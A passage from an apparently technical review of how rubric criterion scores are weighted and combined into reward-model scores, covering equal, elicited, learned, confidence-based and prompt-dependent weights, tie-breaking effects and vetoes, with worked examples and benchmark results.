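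ResearcherBench has 65 research questions and 931 criteria, or about 14 per question. Rao and Callison-Burch used it to compare three AI systems, so each criterion has only three responses. A regression can't determine 14 weights from three totals, and adding questions doesn't help because each question has its own criteria.

Weights for such rubrics have to be equal, assigned by people or predicted. In ResearcherBench, experts assigned each criterion a weight from 1 for a nice-to-have to 3 for a core finding. Researchers can't fit the weight of any single criterion, but they can use thousands of prompts to fit a rule that predicts weights from features that recur, such as a criterion's wording, its type or the judge's confidence.

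### Weights from comparing criteria in pairs

Yang and colleagues show a language model the prompt, the full rubric and two of its criteria, and ask which of the two should carry more weight. The model answers twice, with the criteria in each order, and a preference counts only if the two answers agree. The results fill a table:

$$a_{ij} = \begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if criterion } i \text{ wins}\\ 1/\alpha & \text{if criterion } j \text{ wins}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

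Here $\alpha$ is a fixed number above 1. The weights are the positive numbers, adding up to 1, that satisfy

$$\lambda w_i = \sum_{j=1}^{K} a_{ij} w_j$$

for every criterion. They form the table's principal eigenvector, and $\lambda$ is its largest eigenvalue. Each comparison counts in proportion to the other criterion's weight, so beating an important criterion adds more than beating a trivial one.

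Suppose correctness beats both clarity and concision, those two draw, and $\alpha$ is 3. The weights are then 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the same weights that make response A win in the example of one pair with two winners. If clarity also beats concision, the comparisons are inconsistent. Correctness should weigh three times as much as clarity, and clarity three times as much as concision, so correctness should weigh nine times as much as concision, but the table sets that ratio to 3. The eigenvector gives compromise weights of 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14, which still rank correctness first and concision last. If correctness beats clarity, clarity beats concision, and concision beats correctness, all three weights are equal.

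$\lambda$ equals the number of criteria when the comparisons are fully consistent and is larger otherwise. It is 3.14 for the strict order above and 4.33 for the circle. If the excess passes a threshold, the model receives its earlier answers and reasons and compares every pair again. Yang and colleagues keep the new answers only if they are more consistent. With a single ratio $\alpha$, full consistency is possible only if the criteria fall into at most two levels of importance, so this step favours a split into major and minor criteria.

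The method requires a lot of compute. For seven criteria, it makes 42 queries per round, and with GPT-4.1 it used an average of 40,000 to 186,000 input tokens per prompt, depending on the benchmark. The weights can then be reused for any number of responses to that prompt.

### How much the weights helped

Yang and colleagues tested the weights on six benchmarks of response pairs. Every method used the same criteria and the same yes-or-no verdicts from Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, so only the weights differed. The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent, with half credit for ties.

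| Benchmark | What decides the better response | Equal weights | Weights stated directly | Weights from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | Human preference | 77.1 | 77.8 | **79.5** |
| ResearchQA | Human preference | 58.3 | 58.9 | **61.2** |
| JudgeBench | Factual and logical correctness | 76.2 | 77.0 | **78.3** |
| RM-Bench, Chat | Subtle differences in content | 74.0 | 73.1 | **76.9** |
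| RewardBench, Chat-Hard | Subtle differences in adversarial pairs | 80.5 | 80.2 | **81.8** |
| RewardBench 2, Precise-IF | Following exact instructions | 72.0 | 72.3 | **76.2** |

Weights from comparisons beat equal weights on all six benchmarks, by 2.6 points on average. Asking the model to state all the weights at once added only 0.2 points on average and lowered accuracy on two benchmarks.

Only RubricBench and ResearchQA clearly use labels from people choosing between two responses. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* also describes the labels in the last three rows as human preferences, but those benchmarks target particular flaws, such as a small content error or a failure to follow an instruction. Their labels probably follow from how each pair was made. It is reasonable to credit an aggregator for finding these flaws, but that doesn't measure how well it predicts human preferences.

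The benchmarks also tend to make the worse response look attractive. RubricBench includes misleading surface features, and RM-Bench tests whether a judge is swayed by stylish writing. Equal weights are most likely to fail on such pairs, because several style criteria can outweigh one correctness criterion. The gain may be smaller on ordinary pairs.

Some of the gains amount to very few pairs. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* uses five of the six benchmarks and gives their sizes, which are consistent with the percentages that Yang and colleagues report. On ResearchQA, the gain of 2.9 points is five pairs out of 169. The gain is six pairs out of 456 on Chat-Hard and 11 out of 387 on RM-Bench. Gains of five or six pairs could easily be luck. The gains on Precise-IF (20 pairs out of 480) and RubricBench (27.5 out of 1,147, counting a tie as half) are harder to explain as luck.

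Yang and colleagues also chose the ratio $\alpha$ and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, and they describe no separate set of pairs for choosing them. This favours the new method over equal weights, which have no settings to choose. The advantage from choosing $\alpha$ is probably small, since accuracy changed little across the tested values from 2 upwards.

The result also holds with other judges. Across five judges and six benchmarks, weights from comparisons beat equal weights in 29 of 30 cases, by 1.9 points on average. The judge in the main results had the largest average gain, and the other four had average gains of 1.0 to 2.3 points. The choice of judge mattered far more than the weights. On JudgeBench, equal weights scored 58.9% with verdicts from GPT-4.1-mini and 80.2% with verdicts from Gemini-3.5-Flash.

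One rival method, asking a model to sort criteria into coarse levels of importance, gained about 1.5 points on average, much more than asking for exact numbers. This fits the earlier calculation, in which three levels of weight recovered most of the benefit of exact weights. Another rival method, whitening, ignores importance and gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts are correlated. It gained 1.7 points.

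So a good part of the improvement may come from not counting the same quality twice. Yang and colleagues' comparison prompt also tells the model to rank duplicates and vague catch-all criteria lower, so the results don't separate the effect of importance from that of redundancy. A developer who removed overlapping criteria from a rubric might get much of the gain with equal weights.

### Why equal weights do not give equal influence

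Fan and colleagues also use yes-or-no criteria, but they preserve the judge's confidence by scoring each criterion as the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". A positive score means the judge rated the response as meeting the criterion. Criteria with a large reward gain $\Delta_k$ (the gap in average score between responses that meet a criterion and those that don't) have more influence under equal weights, as explained earlier.

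To find out when this causes errors, Fan and colleagues split the score difference between two responses $i$ and $j$ into three parts:

$$R_i - R_j = \frac{\bar\Delta (S_i - S_j)}{K} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk}) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\varepsilon_{ik} - \varepsilon_{jk})$$

Here $Y_{ik}$ is 1 if response $i$ truly meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, $S_i$ is the number of criteria it meets, $\bar\Delta$ is the average gain, and $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is whatever the judge's score adds beyond its usual level. The first part would be the whole difference if all gains were equal and the judge made no errors. The second part comes from unequal gains, and the third is noise.

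Suppose three criteria have gains of 30, 10 and 10. Response $i$ meets the second and third, and response $j$ meets only the first. The first part favours $i$ by 5.6 and the second favours $j$ by 8.9, so even without noise, $j$ wins by 3.3 despite meeting fewer criteria.

Unequal gains can also help when the better response happens to meet the criteria with large gains. With Mistral-7B's scores on the PointRubric dataset, equal weights correctly ranked 99.0% of pairs where the second part favoured the better response and 86.4% of pairs where it favoured the worse one.

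Making all the gains equal reduced accuracy because it magnified noise (see the section on definitions). Fan and colleagues instead limit extreme scores. They pool all the scores for one prompt, split them into a low and a high cluster, and take the median of each. They then move any score outside the two medians to the nearer one. The aggregator averages the clipped scores with equal weights, so no single criterion can change the difference between two responses by more than the distance between the medians divided by $K$.

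Clipping raised the share of PointRubric groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 77.2% with Mistral-7B and from 84.9% to 85.4% with the stronger Qwen3.6-27B. On pairs, the gains were 0.9 points with Mistral and 0.1 with Qwen. The largest improvement, from 37.0% to 42.1% of groups, was with Qwen on RubricHub-6, whose labels come from a model's review. In all these tests, the correct ranking is again based on the number of criteria each response meets, so equal weights are right by definition.

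### Official and learned weights

A separate test on PointRubric compares three sets of weights. The official weights, 3 for each hard criterion and 1 for each soft criterion, define the correct ranking in this test, so they are exactly right by definition and equal weights are wrong.

The learned weights come from a network with 609 parameters. It takes the judge's scores for all responses to a prompt and each criterion's type (hard or soft), and gives each criterion a positive weight. Fan and colleagues trained it on other prompts, so it predicts weights for criteria it was not trained on. The table shows the percentage of groups ranked entirely correctly.

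| What the aggregator adds up | Judge | Equal weights | Official weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | Mistral-7B | 75.82 | 75.82 | **76.20** |
| Raw scores | Qwen3.6-27B | **81.57** | 80.81 | 81.38 |
| Clipped scores | Mistral-7B | 80.23 | 79.85 | **81.65** |
| Clipped scores | Qwen3.6-27B | 81.00 | 81.38 | **82.92** |
| Yes-or-no verdicts | Mistral-7B | 30.71 | 32.05 | **32.82** |
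| Yes-or-no verdicts | Qwen3.6-27B | 56.81 | 58.54 | **62.00** |

On the raw scores, knowing the true weights didn't help. This is surprising because the true weights are not especially close to equal. If half of a prompt's criteria are hard and all are uncorrelated, the equal-weight total has a correlation of 0.89 with the official total.

One explanation is that the official weights describe how much each criterion matters when the verdicts are correct. A weight of 3 on a judge's scores also triples the judge's errors on that criterion and multiplies any gain the scores already have. If the judge is less reliable on hard criteria, the best weight for its scores would be below 3. Weights that experts state for a rubric would have the same problem, even if they accurately reflect what people value.

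Learned weights did better than equal weights in nine of ten settings, including four that transformed the scores in other ways, but most of the gains were small. The smallest difference between results is 0.19 points, which is presumably one group. The test set would then have about 520 groups, and the learned weights' lead on Mistral's raw scores would be two groups.

### What counting costs

The last two rows of that table have much lower scores than the others. Counting verdicts discards the judge's confidence, and responses to the same prompt often get the same count. In the training part of PointRubric, the correct ranking orders responses by the number of criteria they meet. Counting cut the share of groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 31.4% with Mistral-7B and from 84.9% to 62.8% with Qwen.

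These figures exaggerate the loss because one such tie fails a whole group. The results for pairs are more informative, although ties count as errors there too. With Mistral, raw scores ranked 93.5% of pairs correctly, while counting ranked 74.1% correctly and tied or reversed the rest.

Most of the pairs that counting failed to rank correctly were ties, as results from another aggregator in the same experiment show. This aggregator adds up the judge's probabilities of "yes" instead of its verdicts. It corrected none of the pairs that counting had reversed, yet it got only 6.6% of all pairs wrong, so counting reversed at most 6.6% of pairs. Ties must therefore account for at least 19.3 of the 25.9 points, or about three quarters.

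With half credit for ties, counting would score between 84% and 87%, and the gap to raw scores would shrink from 19 points to between six and 10. For Qwen, the gap would shrink from six points to between one and three. So counting is less accurate than raw scores even when ties get half credit, but the gap is much smaller with a better judge. For choosing the single best response, with credit shared among tied winners, counting scored 95.0% with Qwen, compared with 96.2% for raw scores. With Mistral, it scored 68.1%, compared with 87.1%.

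About 94% of Mistral's probabilities on PointRubric were above 0.98 or below 0.02, so their sum is almost the same as the count. Even so, the small differences between the two were enough to put the better response ahead in roughly three quarters of ties or more. A developer who likes the simplicity of counting could keep the count and use the judge's probabilities only to break ties.

### Do unequal weights gain by breaking ties?

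With equal weights, two responses tie whenever they meet the same number of criteria, whereas with unequal weights they usually tie only if they meet exactly the same criteria. Part of the advantage of unequal weights could therefore come from breaking ties, not from changing the winner in pairs that equal weights had already decided.

How much this is worth depends on the scoring rule. Under half credit, let $t$ be the share of pairs that tie and $a$ the share of those ties that the new weights break correctly. The gain from ties is

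$$t\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Breaking ties at random gives $a = 1/2$ and no gain. If ties count as errors, however, the gain is $ta$, so even random weights can look like an improvement.

This may explain a pattern in the table of official and learned weights. The official weights improved the ranking by 1.3 and 1.7 points when the aggregator counted verdicts, but had no effect or made it worse when the aggregator added up raw scores, which rarely tie. The learned weights' largest gain, 5.2 points, was also on verdicts. Ties count as errors in that experiment, so any unequal weights would probably produce some of these gains by breaking ties.

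Yang and colleagues give half credit for ties, so to improve accuracy their weights must break more than half of the ties correctly or correct some pairs that equal weights ranked the wrong way. They don't report how often equal weights tied. As a rough calculation, suppose a rubric has six criteria, and the better response meets each with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.6, all independently. The two responses then tie in 22% of pairs. Breaking 62% of those ties correctly would add 2.6 points, which equals the average gain. The weights could therefore produce the reported improvement by breaking ties slightly better than chance, without helping on any other pair.

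Evidence that ties can explain nearly all of a gain comes from judges that give one overall score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared two ways of reading a judge's score on a scale from 1 to 9. One uses the mode, the most likely score, which the judge would normally print. The other uses the mean of all nine scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

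| Judge, on RewardBench | Accuracy of mode | Accuracy of mean | Pairs where the mode tied | Mean's accuracy on those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 17% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 35% | 69% |

A tie earns half credit here too. For GPT-4o, breaking the ties adds 3.7 points (0.17 × 0.22) of the total 4.0-point gain. For Llama, it adds about 6.7 of 7.1 points. On pairs that were not tied under the mode, using the mean made almost no net difference.

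When Wang and colleagues let GPT-4o score on a finer scale, from 1 to 99, its most likely scores still tied in 20% of pairs, slightly more than on the coarser scale. Asking the judge to write out its reasoning first usually made the mean less accurate, because the judge then put nearly all the probability on one score. Using the mean instead of the most likely score also raised accuracy on human labels from MT-Bench, from 80.5% to 83.2% for GPT-4o and from 71.9% to 81.5% for Llama. That test used only the 1,132 of 1,814 pairs on which the human raters all agreed, which are probably the easier ones.

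None of the studies of yes-or-no criteria tested random positive weights, the control that led Dawes to abandon the first explanation of why models of experts work. If a tie counts as half a correct prediction, random weights should do slightly worse than equal weights. They would break ties correctly about half the time, which is no better on average than half credit, and they would reverse some pairs that equal weights get right.

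A more useful control would shuffle each prompt's elicited weights among its criteria, so that the weights stay just as unequal but no longer reflect importance. A second control would use the elicited weights only for pairs that equal weights leave tied. If that matched the full method, a developer could keep equal weights and ask a model about importance only when two responses tie, which would also avoid most of the queries.

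### Weighting by the judge's confidence

*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* gives less weight to uncertain verdicts. A verdict on whether a response's tone is empathetic, for example, is less certain than one on whether it has three paragraphs, because tone is a matter of opinion. The judge answers each yes-or-no question six times, with different wording each time, and the majority answer becomes the verdict. The more the answers disagree, the less weight the verdict gets.

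About 2,000 labelled verdicts set the size of the reduction. For each one, let $s_i$ be the share of the six answers that contradict the true label. If a share $s$ of the answers to a new question contradict the majority, the verdict's weight before normalization is

$$\tilde w = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{N + 1}$$

where $N$ is the number of labelled verdicts. This is a p-value from conformal prediction, a method for attaching guarantees to uncertain predictions. The guarantee is that a correct verdict rarely gets a very low weight, provided that the labelled verdicts resemble the new ones. There is no guarantee that a wrong verdict gets a low weight.

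A unanimous verdict always has a weight of 1. If the judge was both unanimous and right on 80% of the labelled verdicts, a new verdict with even one dissenting answer has a weight of only about 0.2, so it has little effect on the result.

The weights also differ between responses to the same prompt. Suppose two responses each meet four of five criteria, but the judge is unsure about the first response's one failure, so that failure gets a weight of only 0.2. The first response scores 4/4.2, or 0.95, and the second scores 0.8, whereas equal weights would leave them tied. The method is therefore more like turning yes-or-no verdicts into graded scores than deciding which criteria matter.

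The method raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across three judges and five benchmarks. The largest gain was on Precise-IF, from 62.5% to 75.9% with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge. Part of the improvement comes from using the majority of six answers as the verdict, which is more reliable than a single answer. Majority verdicts with equal weights raised accuracy by 1.2 points on average, so the weighting accounts for the other 3.5 points.

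Even that comparison puts equal weights at a disadvantage, because the equal-weight version rounds six answers to a single yes or no, while the weighted version also uses how closely the answers agreed. A better baseline would score each criterion by its share of "yes" answers and weight those scores equally. It would use the same six answers and tie much less often, without needing labelled verdicts. The paper doesn't test this baseline, so the 3.5-point difference may come from keeping the judge's uncertainty rather than from unequal weighting.

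### Weights compared with the choice of criteria

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, conclude that once the criteria and verdicts are fixed, changing how the verdicts are combined adds little. Their sample came from HealthBench, which has rubrics written by physicians, and RubricBench. In the simplest aggregation method, a language model rates each criterion's importance from 1 to 5. The other methods group criteria under broader headings and weight them level by level, reduce the weight of correlated criteria, or do both.

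With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the four versions scored between 72.2% and 73.2%, and the simplest scored highest. With Llama-3.1-405B, they scored between 71.3% and 73.3%. These results show that one reasonable set of unequal weights predicts about as well as another, as the flat maximum would suggest. None of the four versions used equal weights, so the experiment doesn't show how well equal weights would have done.

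Qian and colleagues infer that a rubric's success depends more on how its criteria are designed than on how they are combined, but their evidence for this is thin. Choosing criteria by how well they worked on sample responses, after removing invalid ones, raised accuracy on 750 RubricBench pairs from 48.1% to 49.9%. That gain of 1.8 points is no larger than the spread between their aggregators.

On RubricBench, accuracy depended much more on who wrote the criteria than on how they were weighted. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* scored the same pairs with criteria written by experts and with criteria generated by a language model, using equal weights both times. Depending on the judge, accuracy was 78% to 80% with the experts' criteria and 50% to 56% with the generated ones. Weighting the generated criteria by confidence recovered only about one point. On ResearchQA, the generated criteria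 lowered accuracy by three to eight points. The RubricBench gap may be unusually wide because the benchmark was designed to catch evaluators misled by surface features, but no reweighting of yes-or-no criteria in these studies raised accuracy by nearly as much.

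## Aggregators that depend on the prompt, and reward models trained end to end

An aggregator that uses only criterion scores has to apply the same rule to every prompt. Suppose a detailed response scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, and a cautious one scores 0.4 and 0.8. Readers may prefer the detailed response when a chemistry student asks the question, and the cautious one when the prompt mentions a plan to hurt someone. Because the scores are the same in both cases, no function of the scores alone, even a neural one, can predict both preferences. An aggregator that also takes the prompt as input can do so by changing the weights. Weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety favour the detailed response by 0.68 to 0.52, and swapping the weights reverses the result.

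Sometimes the judge can account for the prompt, so the aggregator doesn't have to. The judge also reads the prompt, so a criterion such as "is this safe, given what the user seems to want?" can give the same response different scores on different prompts. Rubrics written for a single prompt can also leave out criteria that don't apply. A prompt-dependent aggregator is most useful when the same general criteria are used for every prompt.

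### ArmoRM: weights set by the prompt

The best-known early example is ArmoRM, described in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong et al., 2024). It scores a response in three steps.

First, a language model with eight billion parameters converts the prompt $x$ and the response $y$ into a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. Nineteen linear regressions each use the hidden state to predict one rating $r_k$, such as helpfulness, truthfulness, safety or code readability. The regressions were fit to about 585,000 rated examples from eight datasets. Some of the ratings came from people and others from GPT-4.

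The second step corrects for length, because most of the ratings rose with verbosity:

$$r'_k = r_k - \lambda_k\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

Wang, Xiong and colleagues chose each $\lambda_k$ so that the corrected rating had no rank correlation with verbosity across a reference dataset. When a rating rises with verbosity, $\lambda_k$ is positive, so the final score subtracts verbosity. They designed this correction rather than learning it from preferences, and it removes the advantage of longer responses even where people like the length.

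In the third step, a small network called the gate reads the hidden state for the prompt alone and produces 19 weights $g_k(x)$, which can't be negative and add up to 1. The score is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\, r'_k(x,y)$$

The gate has about 6.3 million parameters. It was trained on about a million preference pairs using the logistic formula for pairwise choices, while the language model and the 19 regressions stayed fixed.

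Because its weights can't be negative, the gate can't make helpfulness count against a response to a dangerous request. Instead, it has to move weight from helpfulness to a criterion that already favors the better response, such as safety. The gate can also switch off criteria that don't apply to a prompt. Five of the 19 ratings concern code, so code would make up about a quarter of an equally weighted score even when the prompt asks for a wedding speech.

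ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the end-to-end reward model that supplied its language model. Wang, Xiong and colleagues attribute the improvement to the design of ArmoRM and its gate, but they didn't test fixed or equal weights on the same 19 ratings, so the gate's contribution is unknown.

For any one prompt, ArmoRM and the original reward model both compute their scores as linear functions of the same hidden state, so extra information from the response can't explain the gap between them. But ArmoRM also had new training data and a length correction. It was 97.3% accurate on reasoning pairs, compared with 86.4% for the original model, and 96.9% accurate on ordinary chat, compared with 99.4%. The gate's training data included 80,000 pairs from a mathematics dataset, which could account for much of the gain in reasoning.

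The missing test would only require replacing the gate's output with equal weights of 1/19, or with the gate's average weights. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, already computes the equal-weight average of ArmoRM's 19 regressions. It treats this average as an approximation because the true weights change with the prompt.

### Direct tests of prompt-dependent weights

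Image generation offers a more direct comparison. *CARINOX* (2025) uses four reward models to score images, normally with equal weights. In one experiment, the weights depended on what the prompt tested, such as colour, shape or counting:

$$w_i = \frac{4\rho_i}{\sum_j \rho_j}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the correlation between reward model $i$ and human preferences in that category. The experiment used the benchmark's own category labels, so misclassified prompts could not have worsened the result. The new weights still made "only marginal changes".

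This may be because the formula tends to produce fairly even weights. If the four correlations were 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, the weights would be 0.75, 1, 1 and 1.25. The weighted total would then have a correlation of more than 0.98 with the equal-weight total if the four scores were uncorrelated, and higher still if they were positively correlated.

Gating did help in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), which compared training with a constraint-satisfaction reward on every prompt to training that applied the reward only when the prompt called for it. The gated version did better with both preference rewards tested and according to both judges.

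The two results fit the earlier calculations, in which modest differences in weight hardly changed the ranking but irrelevant criteria made it considerably worse. They suggest that deciding which criteria apply to a prompt matters more than adjusting their weights. Both studies concern images, so they are only indirect evidence about text.

### When a criterion counts against a response

Verbosity is also the best-documented case where equal weights give a criterion the wrong sign. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 people rate responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes. They trained reward models to predict all five ratings and combined the predictions in a weighted sum. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes the same design for a larger model. NVIDIA built both models and recommends the weights below in their documentation. The last column comes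 from the human ratings.

| Attribute | Weight, Llama 3 70B model | Weight, Nemotron-4 340B model | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | **−0.40** | **−0.33** | 0.06 |

Suppose two responses both score 3 for helpfulness, 4 for coherence and 2 for complexity. The first scores 4 for correctness and 1 for verbosity, while the second scores 3 for correctness and 4 for verbosity. With equal weights, the first totals 14 and the second 16, so the longer and less correct response wins. The first response wins with the 70B model's weights, by 7.65 to 5.65, and also with sign-only weights (−1 for verbosity and +1 for everything else), by 12 to 8.

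The sign of each weight matters much more here than its exact size. If helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, the other attributes are uncorrelated, and all five have the same spread, an equally weighted sum with the right signs has a correlation of 0.98 with the 70B model's total and ranks about 7% of pairs in the opposite order. If verbosity is given a plus sign instead, the correlation falls to 0.79 and the share of reversed pairs rises to 21%.

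It can be hard to tell whether a criterion should have a positive or negative weight. The *llama3 70B SteerLM RM* model card defines verbosity as the amount of detail relative to what the prompt asks for, which could be good or bad. Verbosity correlates slightly positively with helpfulness, so a developer who set each sign from that correlation would give it a positive weight. But a criterion that correlates positively with quality can still need a negative weight if the other scores already reflect its benefits, such as covering every point.

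The negative weight may also reflect the benchmark more than people's preferences. Wang, Dong and colleagues searched for the weights that worked best on RewardBench, then reported the models' accuracy on the same benchmark. When they used the 70B model to train chatbots, they kept the weights for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and dropped complexity and verbosity. Someone using equal weights could also drop a criterion when it is unclear whether a higher score is better.

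*REMOR* (2025), which trains a language model to write peer reviews, fits weights for different aspects of a review to human preferences. Some weights came out negative, which the paper calls "not qualitatively sensible", so the final method forces them to be positive. The constraint can be right, because a regression on overlapping criteria often gives one of them a spurious negative weight. But the verbosity example shows that a negative weight can also be reasonable. Testing the weights with and without the constraint on new preference pairs would be a better guide than whether their signs seem sensible.

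### Small linear models on judge scores

Sometimes the scores come from a prompted language model and only the weights come from training. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) break an overall preference into named features and prompt a language model to score responses on each one. A logistic regression then combines the scores, using one fitted weight per feature for all prompts. They argue that choosing the features in advance makes the model more transparent and less likely to overfit the preference data. The regression can use only what the features measure, while an end-to-end reward model can pick up any pattern, even an accidental one, that separates preferred from rejected responses in its training pairs.

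OpenAI used a similar linear model to teach a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, have a language model estimate the probability that each of a list of statements about a response is true, for example that it contains an apology or criticizes the user. They add the weighted probabilities to the score of an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness:

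$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \phi_i$$

There are 18 to 23 features $\phi_i$, depending on whether the chatbot should comply, refuse briefly or refuse with sympathy. Each of the three cases has its own weights, so the aggregator depends on the prompt. Separate weights solve the problem of a criterion that changes sign, such as full compliance, which is desirable in one case and unacceptable in another.

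The features also include interactions that Mu and colleagues built by hand. Five of them are probabilities that a response belongs to a certain class, such as "ideal", calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant statements and rescaling the results. If an ideal refusal needs three properties and each has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.73. If one drops to 0.1, the product falls to 0.08, even though the other two are still 0.9. So the model is linear in its features, but it isn't a plain sum of the individual judgments.

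Mu and colleagues fitted the weights by generating four responses of different quality for each prompt, ranking them by written rules, and penalizing any pair in which the better response didn't score at least 1 point higher. About 300 prompts per case were enough. People labelled only 518 responses, to check the language model's judgments. No human preferences went into the weights, so the weights reproduce a written policy.

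Mu and colleagues also set weights by hand for the five classes, ranging from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for disallowed content. They trained a chatbot with each set of weights, measured how often it avoided disallowed content and how often it answered harmless requests, and combined the two percentages into an F1 score.

| Weights | Avoided disallowed content | Answered harmless requests | F1 | Refused in the ideal style |
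|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5% | **93.7%** | **94.1%** | **76.7%** |
| Set by hand | 96.2% | 90.3% | 93.1% | 2.9% |
| Set by hand, times ten | **98.6%** | 87.7% | 92.9% | 67.5% |

(The original table appears to have the headings of the first two columns swapped, since the text says that the hand-set weights led to more unnecessary refusals.)

The fitted weights lead by about one point of F1, which is roughly the standard error of each figure. Refusal style did collapse under the hand-set weights, but multiplying them all by ten mostly repaired it. Their relative sizes were good enough, but their sum was too small compared with the helpfulness score. The scale of an equal-weight sum doesn't affect the ranking when the sum is the whole score, but a developer who adds it to another score has to choose the scale, which then acts as a weight.

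### Vetoes

A weighted sum lets strengths make up for any weakness. For example, if someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, a friendly, clear response that wrongly says yes could score higher than a plain, correct one.

| | Tone | Clarity | Structure | Safety | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2 | **29** |
| Response B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 28 |

A wins under equal weights. Raising the weight on safety above 1.125 would make B win, but a fixed safety weight becomes less effective as style criteria are added to the rubric. With six style criteria and the same gaps, the weight would have to exceed 2.25, and with twelve, 4.5.

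A veto doesn't have this problem. If $U$ is the ordinary total, a veto on safety with a pass mark $t$ is

$$V = \begin{cases} U & \text{if } s_{\text{safety}} \ge t \\ U - M & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $M$ is larger than any possible difference in $U$. With a pass mark of 5, B wins however many style criteria there are.

A weighted sum with hand-set weights can act as a veto if safety is a yes-or-no criterion with a large enough weight. With nine other yes-or-no criteria that each have a weight of 1, a safety weight of 10 guarantees that a safe response beats an unsafe one. With graded scores, such a large weight would also let the difference between a 9 and a 10 on safety outweigh most other differences. An additive model can avoid this by scoring safety on a curve that is steep around the pass mark and flat above it. Only a veto that depends on the prompt needs more than this,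 because the aggregator has to take the type of prompt into account. For example, a false statement ruins medical advice but may be fine in a short story.

Vetoes are more vulnerable to a judge's errors than weighted sums are, because a single false alarm is enough to reject a response. The largest grader that Mu and colleagues tested was right about disallowed content 96.9% of the time. If it erred equally often on safe and unsafe responses, and one response in 100 was unsafe, about three quarters of its vetoes would fall on safe responses. Yu and Kuncel made a similar point about experts who act on rare, disqualifying flaws when hiring.

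Few experiments compare vetoes with sums. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training runs in which a gate made secondary rewards depend on whether the answer was correct. Training still worked when a plain linear sum replaced the gate, but the results were worse and declined over time. Of the changes to the reward's structure, giving the gate a constant strength produced the worst results, worse even than removing the gate. The text-to-image study also compared vetoes applied to every image with vetoes applied only where they were relevant to the prompt. The effect of this restriction varied between rewards. Neither test used people's choices between text responses, so it remains unclear whether vetoes would predict those choices better than sums.

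### Why might an end-to-end reward model do better?

An end-to-end reward model can learn all of these things at once, and it can respond to qualities that no criterion names. If it beats an equal-weight sum, the cause could be better weights, a better functional form or more information from the response. Separating them takes a series of aggregators that each add one thing:

| Aggregator | What a gain over the row above would show |
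|---|---|
| Equal weights on the criterion scores | – |
| Fitted linear weights on the same scores | Better weights |
| A flexible function of the same scores | Better functional form |
| The same function, with the prompt as an extra input | Weights or rules that should depend on the prompt |
| A reward model that reads the response | More information |

Liu and colleagues' results on hotel sentences cover the first three rows. Fitted weights helped there, and a neural aggregator added nothing. The last comparison is the hardest to make fairly. The judge and the reward model need the same underlying language model and the same labels. Otherwise, the reward model may score higher because its language model is stronger or because it was trained on more data. Adding the reward model's score to the flexible aggregator as one more criterion is a useful extra check. If accuracy rises on new pairs,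 the reward model's score must contain information that the criterion scores lack.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), from NVIDIA, compares several reward models trained from the same 70-billion-parameter language model on the same responses. Annotators both rated these responses on the five attributes and chose between them.

| Training | RewardBench | Its Chat-Hard category |
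|---|---|---|
| Predict all five ratings, then combine them | 92.4 | **85.5** |
| Predict only the helpfulness rating | **93.0** | 84.2 |
| Learn from choices | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Learn from choices, with strong preferences counting more | 92.7 | 83.5 |

The overall scores have standard errors of about half a point, so the best end-to-end model trained only on choices and the five-attribute model are effectively tied. When both models can read the whole response, reducing it to five ratings and adding them up lowers the score little or not at all. But the experiment doesn't show that equal weights on narrower criteria would do as well, because the sum used unequal weights and the five ratings include helpfulness, which the annotation guidelines describe as an overall quality rating.

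RewardBench also doesn't purely test human preference, because GPT-4 supplied some of its labels. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared their best model with another whose training data apparently included GPT-4's judgments. The two models scored within 2.2 points of each other on the parts of Chat-Hard that people had labelled, but the other model scored 11 to 19 points higher on the parts that GPT-4 had labelled. A reward model can therefore gain a large lead by learning to match one model's judgments.

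### Results on shared benchmarks

More recent results allow a rough comparison between criterion sums and end-to-end models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports accuracy on two of the benchmarks Yang and colleagues used to test criterion weights, for reward models trained on three earlier preference datasets.

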